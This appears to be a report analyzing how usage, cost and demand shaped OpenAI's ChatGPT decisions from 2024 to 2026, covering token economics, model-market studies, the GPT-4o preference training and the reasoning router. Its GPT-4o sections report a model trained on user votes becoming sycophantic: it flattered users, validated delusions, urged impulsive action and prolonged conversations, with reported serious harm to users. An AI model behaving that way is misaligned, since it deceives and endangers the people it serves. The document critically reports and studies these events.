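An invented example shows how the most important customers can depend on what is counted. Suppose an assistant has 950 casual users and 50 heavy users. Each month, a casual user sends 100 messages, receives 200 tokens per answer and brings in 30 cents from advertisements. A heavy user pays $20 a month, sends 500 messages and uses 4,000 tokens per answer, most of them for hidden reasoning. A million tokens cost the company $2 on the small model that serves casual users and $9 on the large model that serves heavy users.

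| Invented monthly figures | 950 casual users | 50 heavy users | Heavy users' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 95,000 | 25,000 | 21% |
| Tokens | 19 million | 100 million | 84% |
| Revenue | $285 | $1,000 | 78% |
| Computing cost | $38 | $900 | 96% |
| Left after computing | $247 | $100 | 29% |

The heavy users are 5% of the people but supply most of the tokens and revenue, so a manager who tracked either number would build for them. Once the cost of computation is subtracted, though, the casual users are worth more than twice as much. If the large model's tokens cost $4 per million instead of $9, the heavy users would bring in $600 after that cost and again be the more valuable group. The cost of running a model can fall that far within a year, so the most profitable customers may change even if usage stays the same.

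The casual users in the example are profitable only because of advertising. Evans sees OpenAI's advertising project partly as a way to cover the cost of serving the 90% or more of users who don't pay. It could also let OpenAI give them its latest and most expensive models, in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more. In the example, a casual user who switched to the heavy users' model and 4,000-token answers would cost $3.60 a month, 12 times what the advertisements bring in.

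### Untapped demand or missing demand

OpenAI and Evans interpret the light use of ChatGPT in opposite ways. OpenAI sees untapped demand. It says people need both access to the tools and "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use them in real work. In its view, training and better connections to everyday software would release that demand.

Evans calls talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that the product doesn't yet meet a need many people have. Someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week may be just as stuck with a better model. Evans thinks it at least equally likely that such people don't know where to start when they face a blank screen, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need.

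The sevenfold gap among Plus subscribers can't settle the dispute because it compares users with one another, whereas the overhang is supposed to be the difference between what people do with the models and what the models can do. OpenAI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Almost every product has heavy and light users, and a programmer would use more reasoning than someone planning meals even if both knew exactly what ChatGPT could do and used it as much as they needed. Subscription price is unlikely to explain the gap, since everyone compared was on the same plan.

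OpenAI also reports that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that some of these users may have no data to analyze. The article adds that reasoning tokens don't measure productivity and that OpenAI would gain from the heavier use it recommends.

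The later growth of Codex gives both sides some support. Lawyers and salespeople started using an agent once they had access to one, which suggests that they had uses for AI that the chat window hadn't served. This is the kind of demand OpenAI claimed existed. But a different kind of product met it, which fits Evans's suspicion that the chatbot was part of the problem. Models also improved during those months, so the growth figures don't show how much of the increase came from the product and how much from the model.

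Evans's essay also quotes OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo, explaining that two research leaders set the company's long-run direction. In her account, a researcher tells her about "something pretty cool" after months of work and asks how she will use it in chat and in enterprise products. Evans concludes that a product chief at an AI lab doesn't control the roadmap and has to turn the researchers' results into buttons in the product. Simo's account supports the research-led explanation more directly than most public remarks do, but it covers only where features begin. Managers may still look at revenue or user numbers when they decide how many chips each feature gets.

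### Whether buyers choose stronger or cheaper models

Demand for frontier capability is easier to see where buyers choose their own model and pay by the token. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies and switch between them by changing one setting. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public records with data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It rates models with an index based on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

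On OpenRouter, the rating of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December, while the average price per token stayed roughly the same. Any given level of capability was getting cheaper, and buyers used the saving to move to higher-rated models. But in December even the 90th-percentile token came from a model rated about 0.6, when the best available rated above 0.7. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses, the extra capability of the best models isn't worth its price.

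How much capability buyers want depends on the job. The average capability rating was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Prices don't follow capability exactly. Search engine optimization (getting websites to rank higher in search results) had the highest average price, at $1.40 per million input tokens, while translation cost 17 cents and legal work 16 cents.

New releases also had different effects on token use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model from Anthropic, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but well behind the frontier, and its tokens seemed to add to existing use. Existing customers mostly upgraded to the stronger model, while the cheaper one seems to have made new uses affordable. These are simple comparisons of use before and after a release, so other events in the same weeks could have contributed.

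*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a later study, shows how quickly some buyers abandon a model that is no longer the best. In OpenRouter sales up to October 2026, the typical frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4% of that share left after a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The market was growing so fast that a typical model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite its far smaller share.

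How fast a model lost share again depended on the use. A frontier model lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but there was no decline in translation. A lab that sells to programmers must therefore release a stronger model every few months to keep its share, while a lab that sells translation has much less reason to.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the average price paid per token fell by 17% a year, while the price of a fixed level of capability, adjusted for speed and other features, fell by 71% a year. Buyers could have cut their price per token by 71% a year by staying at the same level of capability, but they used most of that saving to move to better models and took only a little of it as lower prices.

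Reports from 2026 give more signs that buyers are switching to cheaper models. According to second-hand figures in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens grew from 18% of OpenRouter requests in January to 41% in June. Among Ramp's business customers, the share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Kharazian told *Fortune* that companies were setting cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra as the default for their staff. However, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the September share was still higher than at the start of July, so part of the fall may be the end of a surge that followed new releases. A cheap model from 2026 can also match an expensive one from 2025, so buyers who pay less aren't necessarily accepting less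 capability than before.

These reports seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that frontier requests per user on its business plans more than tripled between April and November. However, OpenAI counted requests over seven months, while Ramp counted tokens over a few weeks and included other companies' models. Who chooses the model may also matter, because an employee using ChatGPT rarely sees the bill, while a company that pays by the token has a strong reason to check whether a cheaper model would do.

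It is also unsettled whether lower prices increase total spending. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sell the same open model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. A host that charged 10% less served about 11% more tokens. Some of that extra business came from other hosts, so a market-wide price cut should raise total use by less, and total spending would fall in the short run. Over a longer period, however, spending has risen. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Companies may need months to find new uses for cheaper models, but better models and new products also contributed to the growth.

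OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026), and programming makes up about half of its classified use. Its customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price and capability than other buyers. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own chat assistants. Most people on ChatGPT use whichever model OpenAI makes the default, so a shift in traffic there to a new model usually reflects OpenAI's choice rather than the users'.

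## GPT-4o and training on users' preferences

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). During that time OpenAI trained new versions of GPT-4o on ordinary users' choices, which makes it the clearest documented case of mass demand shaping a model. People preferred the results and came back more often. The training also made GPT-4o more likely to flatter, and some users came to serious harm while relying on it.

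### How users' choices trained the model

ChatGPT often showed people two answers to the same question and asked them to pick one. It did this millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). OpenAI used the choices to train later versions of the model, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

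A language model first learns to predict text, then learns how to answer people in a second stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it generate its own answers to many prompts. Reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

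Engineers can turn users' choices into a reward signal by training a second model to predict which of two answers people would pick. That model can then score any number of answers that no user has seen. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* describes a method that does not need this second model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The guide recommends this method for chat messages with "the right tone and style". OpenAI has not published which method LUPO used.

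Either method can turn a slight preference among users into something a model does every time. Suppose that 52% of people prefer an answer that opens with a compliment and 48% prefer the same answer without it. With a million comparisons, the sampling error is about 0.05 percentage points, so the preference is unmistakable. Unless it could tell which users dislike compliments, a model trained only to win comparisons would open every answer with one, and nearly half of users would get the version they liked less.

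### How LM Arena ranks models

The public website LM Arena measures much the same thing. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two models side by side and votes for one, and the site ranks the models by their votes. Leaderboards of this kind usually borrow the scale of chess ratings, on which a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of the votes between them:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

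A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%, so even a clear leader loses many comparisons.

OpenAI ran similar comparisons internally and called the result the "win rate". A model trained on the choices of ChatGPT users should do well on LM Arena, because both the training and the test reward answers that users prefer. A person involved told the *Journal* that with this kind of training "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Votes partly reflect a model's ability, since people will often reject an answer they can see is wrong. But few visitors are likely to check a calculation or look up a reference, so a wrong answer can win if it is pleasant and confident.

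### What the training improved

People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena, it did far better than the company had expected. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily use a "wow" bump.

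A lab can therefore make a model more appealing to users while barely changing what it can do, though one update can change both. An update in March 2025 made GPT-4o better at math, science and coding, and also more flattering.

The rise in daily use is harder to attribute to the training. GPT-4o could also handle images and sound, and its launch was widely publicized. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model, when hardly anyone could have grown attached to its manner. The image generator released in spring 2025 also brought in users. An A/B test avoids this problem by giving different versions to different users at the same time, and OpenAI ran one before its next update.

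### The April 2025 update

OpenAI did not always pay much attention to how often people used its products. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that in early 2023 the company hired a firm to measure its audience. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

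That month, engineers made many candidate updates to GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This result is stronger evidence than the "wow" bump, although the size of the difference isn't public.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25. Users were soon posting examples of its sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged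 them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if no answer's individual scores change.

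| Invented scores | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs-up counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if thumbs-up counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the smaller weight, training favors the frank answer. With the larger one, it favors flattery.

OpenAI's account also explains why its tests missed the fault. The model did well on the standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test accurately showed that users liked the model, but their approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Managers decided that this impression did not outweigh the test results, which OpenAI called "the wrong call".

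OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but according to the *New York Times*, three employees said the tone team had set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack to discuss it. Schechner and colleagues also report that some staff had warned earlier that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022.

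In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but return visits, which reflect more than a momentary reaction, had also favored HH. Someone may come back every day because ChatGPT is useful or because it is flattering, and a count of visits doesn't show which.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. It restored the March update, and Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding, so its interest in capability helped keep hundreds of millions of people using a flattering model.

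### Harm to users and OpenAI's reply

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some users came to believe they had made world-changing discoveries or could talk to spirits. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026 and said most involved GPT-4o.

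These cases don't show how often GPT-4o caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI and some others say the causal role of AI is unsettled, and a product with 800 million weekly users will have many who are already ill. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so this figure can't measure the harm GPT-4o did. Still, agreeing with a delusion is dangerous, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on a signal that rewarded agreement.

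OpenAI and MIT had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign that a product is doing people good, though this doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since lonely or troubled people may turn to ChatGPT more.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it carefully balances user feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing". The April update had also gone through expert review, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to the reviewers' doubts. Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat faults in behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and says it limited the influence of user feedback in later training. Outsiders can't easily check either change. Altman's December 2025 memo, which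 called for "better use of user signals", suggests that the company still saw value in training on user feedback.

State authorities have since taken up the dispute. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI in June 2026 on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Eight states filed suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

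### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which included a router that selected when to use slower reasoning. By OpenAI's measures, the new model was a large improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports that, when using reasoning, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in about half the cases in a test covering more than 40 occupations. GPT-5 was also less agreeable by design and better at recognizing users in distress.

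OpenAI removed the older models from consumer accounts without notice. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Many people found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", as Willison recorded. Turley told The Verge that removing it had been "a miss" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

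Businesses and programmers bought more of the stronger GPT-5 while chat users were demanding GPT-4o. Altman told Platformer that API revenue roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that later models had the warmth and support for creative work that people had asked for. Some business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports another reason that the announcement did not mention: officials said in internal meetings they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

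Safety and legal pressure therefore influenced the decision alongside low use. A company that only followed demand would have had little reason to remove a model that some subscribers still paid to use, unless keeping it cost more than those subscribers brought in.

### Whether OpenAI mistook a vocal minority for the public

Few people protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months, but they came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. Those accounts amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of people had such relationships with a model.

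Their reasons were mostly personal. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described dependence on it for work. In Wu's, 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 11% mentioned personalized help or a shared history of working together. Lai also found that posts about losing the freedom to choose were more likely to use the language of rights. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI removed the model, and a few months' notice might have reduced it.

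The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) estimated that it meant about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users, while the *Journal* suggested several hundred thousand. By then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one daily user in twenty was eligible, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT could also switch sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's selection, so people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support did not always get it. OpenAI had also spent months making its newer models warmer, which gave people less reason to return to GPT-4o.

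The evidence for a wider preference comes from people who were not protesting. Users who picked between two answers were generally not campaigning for a model, and people in the A/B test returned to HH more often without being asked their opinion of it. LM Arena's voters, a different group, also favored GPT-4o. Like message counts, these signals give heavy users more weight, and thumbs-up ratings come only from people who bother to click. The signals also measure only which answers people liked in the moment.

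In April, the disagreement between the most vocal users and the quiet majority had seemed to run the other way, with A/B testers liking HH and the most vocal users hating it. One possible reason is that people enjoy praise that seems personal but stop valuing it once they see on social media that everyone gets it. A company that listened only to complaints would have concluded in April that users wanted less flattery and in August that they wanted more.

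How ordinary users felt about GPT-5 is less clear. Heath reports that in August Turley said usage had risen since its release, and contrasted "a vocal set of power users" with the wider audience. By October he was telling staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One company goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes The Information's later report that growth after GPT-5 was weaker than OpenAI had hoped, even though weekly users reached a record 910 million. Google released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5, so the weaker growth may have had little to do with the model's manner.

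In response to the protest, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers. Free users had also lost the model but did not get it back, which fits the paying-minority explanation better than the mass-demand one. The wider demand for warmth had a more lasting effect. OpenAI said that feedback from Plus and Pro users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings that let people choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be.

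## Automatic reasoning for free ChatGPT users, August to December 2025

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it also began giving some free users slower, more carefully reasoned answers that they had not asked for. A router, software that picks a model for each question, determined who got them. Four months later, OpenAI removed the router from free accounts. The episode is a rough natural experiment because a huge number of people received a capability that very few had been choosing.

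### How the router worked

Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model had to find it in a menu called the model picker. Altman had conceded that "we hate the model picker as much as you do", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model with a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and used the router to choose between them. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems made of several models had been around since about 2018.

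OpenAI published little about how the router chose a model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the choice depended on the question's type and complexity, whether answering it required tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard". The router also learned from users' behavior. Once someone reached a usage limit, it sent their further questions to smaller versions of the models.

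A good router sends a question to the reasoning model only when the better answer is worth the wait:

(gain in the chance of a good answer) × (value of a good answer) > (extra waiting time) × (value of the user's time)

Suppose reasoning adds 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second. The wait costs 10 cents. If the fast model already gets a question about a film's release date right 99% of the time, and the right answer is worth a dollar to the user, reasoning can add at most one cent of value. But if someone asks about a tax deduction worth $50, and reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%, it adds $5.

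The router had to estimate from the conversation's text how much reasoning would improve the answer and how much a mistake would matter. Even when it estimated both correctly, the user noticed the 20-second wait but usually couldn't tell that it had prevented a mistake. Users can therefore get better answers from reasoning and still be less likely to come back.

The router also mostly added cost for free users. It could save money on people who used a reasoning model for everything, by sending their easy questions to the fast model, but hardly any free users did that. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, saw the router as groundwork for earning money from free users, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to accept the expense.

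### What the usage figures measure

Three days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Willison (2025) observed that the post showed how few people had used the old model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

These are shares of people, so the share of messages that went to a reasoning model could be much smaller. If every free user sent five messages a day and the router picked messages at random, sending 1.4% of them to the reasoning model would be enough to reach 7% of users. If the router instead sent every message from 7% of users and none from the rest, the share would be 7%. If reasoning added 3,000 tokens to a 300-token answer and every token cost the same, generating free users' answers would cost 14% more in the first case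 and 70% more in the second.

A daily figure can also understate how many people use reasoning occasionally. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers used it each day. These might have been the same people every day or, at the other extreme, different people each day, in which case almost half of subscribers used it at least once a week.

Low use of the picker is weak evidence that people did not want reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that most users don't know ChatGPT has models with different abilities, and that many who do know can't tell which one suits their question. Usage among Plus subscribers is stronger evidence, since they had paid for ChatGPT and were presumably more interested in its features, and 93% of them did not use a reasoning model on a typical day. Some of them may not have understood the picker either,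 and others may have had no difficult questions.

The rise after the launch is also a poor measure of demand, because OpenAI could have raised or lowered the figure by changing the router's threshold. The 24% for Plus also includes people who chose GPT-5 Thinking themselves, and many subscribers were probably trying out a new model that week. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that Altman had promised to double Plus subscribers' usage limits, and the router had malfunctioned on launch day, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. A figure from the first three days may therefore differ from the share in a normal month.

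The figures show that the default strongly affected how many free users used reasoning. Each day, at least 6% of free users asked a question that OpenAI's software selected for reasoning, and almost none of them had been choosing a reasoning model themselves.

### Why OpenAI removed it

On December 11, 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. They could still get reasoning by selecting "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

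WIRED's report, *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), gives a less flattering reason for the rollback, citing a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily active users. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question, and they cost more to run. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of the model marketplace OpenRouter, told WIRED that 20 seconds of "thinking dots" was "just not very engaging". He added that chatbots compete with Google Search, which has always put speed first.

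OpenAI's argument about choice is hard to accept, because offering free users automatic switching as an optional setting, as subscribers had, would have given them more choice. Its claim about preference is more plausible and fits WIRED's account, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and visit less often.

The claim about daily users comes from one anonymous source, who gave no figure. A small effect would be enough to worry OpenAI. If the router reached 7% of users each day and made them five percentage points less likely to return the next day, the daily audience would be about 0.35% smaller. That drop would be too small to see on a graph of total use, especially while Google's new image generator was also drawing people away. With this many users, a randomized comparison between accounts with and without the router could easily detect it. If the source was right, OpenAI probably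 had such a comparison.

Gizmodo stressed the savings and suggested that OpenAI expected many free users not to notice the change. Cost would also explain why OpenAI removed the router only from the plans that brought in the least money. But subscribers may ask harder questions, in which case the router would have been more useful to them regardless of cost.

In November, OpenAI gave its fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, "light adaptive reasoning" for tougher questions, so the router may have been less useful by the time OpenAI removed it on December 11. OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 that day, so comparing use before and after would not isolate the router's effect.

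Both Gizmodo and The Decoder were concerned about safety because the router had been sending conversations with people in distress to reasoning models, but OpenAI had stopped doing this two months earlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 3 report that GPT-5 Instant had become as good as GPT-5 Thinking at these conversations and would handle them from then on.

### What subscribers did with slower answers

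Changes to the paid plans show that subscribers also wanted faster answers. In September 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 Thinking took too long, OpenAI let subscribers choose how long the model thought and made a shorter setting the default. It shortened that default again on January 10, 2026, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and once more on February 3, "based on testing". It also added an "Answer now" button, which stops the reasoning and answers immediately.

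The people affected by these changes had chosen a reasoning model, or the router had selected one for them, and many still wanted it to finish sooner. The comparison is also cleaner than the December reversal because the thinking time changed while the model stayed the same. However, OpenAI has not published the results, and less thinking also saves it money. OpenAI kept a longer setting for those who preferred it, so the changes don't show that people wanted no reasoning.

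### How to separate waiting, quality and cost

When the router sent a question to the reasoning model, the wait, the quality of the answer and OpenAI's costs all changed together. A clean test would vary the wait and the quality separately. OpenAI could take the questions that the router would have sent to a reasoning model and assign users at random to one of four treatments:

| Answer comes from | No extra wait | 20-second wait |
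| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast model | Ordinary fast answer | Fast answer, deliberately delayed |
| Reasoning model | Reasoned answer on faster hardware | Ordinary reasoned answer |

Comparing the columns would show how much people dislike waiting for an answer of the same quality, and comparing the rows would show whether they value a better answer when the wait is the same. If people came back equally often after fast answers of either quality, better reasoning would do little for OpenAI's audience even if it took no extra time.

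The treatment that combines reasoning with no extra wait is the hardest to provide, but it is becoming feasible. Since September 2026, OpenAI has sold a faster version of its Astra model, called Ultrafast, to subscribers who pay $500 a month. The company could afford to provide it to a small test group.

Users don't see what an answer costs to compute, so OpenAI would only need to record the cost and compare it with any gain in visits or subscriptions. The test should run for several weeks, because users may need a few good answers to learn that the wait is worthwhile. Experts should also grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If OpenAI relied on return visits alone, it would repeat the mistake it made with GPT-4o, when it trusted a measure that flattery could raise.

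OpenAI could run a separate test of whether people avoided reasoning because they didn't know about it. It could show half of its free users a button that offered a more careful answer and stated the expected wait, while the other half kept the old menu. OpenAI introduced a "Think" button in August 2026, but it gave the button to all free users, and its announcement does not include the share who press it.

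### Default models in late 2026

The router had disappeared from most individual accounts by the end of October 2026. OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14 and gave no reason. ChatGPT can still change models for safety. The table combines the release notes with OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Default model | How to get more reasoning | Automatic reasoning |
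| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | Think button, which gives Luna more time | No automatic switching |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Medium or High setting | Retired in September 2026 |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | Medium to Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro, which uses Astra | Retired in September 2026 |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | Medium to Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro | Optional setting |

Free and Go users began receiving GPT-6 Luna, the small GPT-6 model, in place of GPT-5.6 Luna on October 8. The help page still listed the older version, probably because the rollout was gradual.

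The more important change came in March 2026, when free users' reasoning option began using a small model, at first GPT-5.4 mini and later Luna. Free users can no longer get OpenAI's strongest reasoning, even by choosing the reasoning option. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticized this in August. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default and that free users' capabilities had only grown. The Decoder accepted that the free tier had improved but stood by its criticism because free users once had access to the stronger reasoning models.

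The Think button also advertises the paid plans. In the picture OpenAI published, pressing it opens a box titled "Get smarter answers", which offers an upgrade to Plus alongside deeper reasoning. This advertising fits the paying-minority explanation. In the same month, OpenAI removed message limits on free text chats, which fits mass demand better. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interprets the change as an attempt to keep the audience growing.

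Better fast models have eased the trade-off more than faster reasoning has. On OpenAI's test of medical, legal and financial questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62% fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol gave 68% fewer. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 of every 100 answers, Luna would make them in about four and Sol in about three. Free users now lose little on questions like these by not having the larger Sol, although the test doesn't cover long calculations or proofs.

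OpenAI has also shortened the wait without dropping the reasoning. GPT-6 can start its answer while it is still reasoning and add to it later. On questions that need a web search, GPT-6 Instant starts answering 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant did, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It may not finish sooner, though. The same article reports that Luna's average answer on a medical test grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289, so users may spend longer reading even when the answer starts sooner.

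OpenAI has gone further in favoring speed for the simplest questions. Since April 2026, a feature called Fast answers has responded to common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, when ChatGPT already has a reliable answer ready. The company told WIRED in 2025 that the router might return for free users once the technology improved. Ten months later, after several faster models had come out, free users still had to press a button to make ChatGPT think for longer.

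## OpenAI's changes of priority from December 2025 to December 2026

Sam Altman told OpenAI staff to set other projects aside and improve ChatGPT ten days before the company removed automatic reasoning from free accounts. A year later, Greg Brockman told staff that revenue mattered more than the number of users. In between, OpenAI closed side projects, focused on programmers and businesses, began selling advertisements and lost several senior executives. Because chips were scarce, prioritizing one project usually meant delaying another. These changes are therefore better evidence for choosing between the three explanations than an ordinary product launch is.

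### Upgrades that most users barely noticed

By the end of 2025, some OpenAI employees thought ChatGPT's users had stopped responding to better models. The Information reported their observations on December 18 in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*. One employee said that in earlier years usage had surged after every big upgrade, because people easily found ways to get useful answers from the new model. ChatGPT was still gaining users in 2025, but several employees said that gains in the model's intelligence, such as its new ability to handle in-depth research and calculations, didn't seem to matter to most of them. OpenAI's research on reasoning had been largely separate from people's everyday needs.

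A model can improve a great deal without users noticing. Suppose someone sends 26 messages a week, about the average in mid-2025, of which 25 are ordinary questions and one is hard. If an upgrade raises the share of good answers to ordinary questions from 70% to 90%, this person gets five more good answers a week. If a later upgrade raises only the chance of a good answer to the hard question, from 40% to 80%, they get one more good answer every two and a half weeks, and they may not be able to tell it from a bad one.

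Employees' impressions are weaker evidence than an experiment, and a product with hundreds of millions of users can't keep growing as it did in its first year, however good the next model is. Still, the account fits what WIRED heard about the router, which gave free users better reasoning and reportedly made them visit less. Users weren't indifferent to every improvement, though. Image use jumped in the same year, after OpenAI released a better generator.

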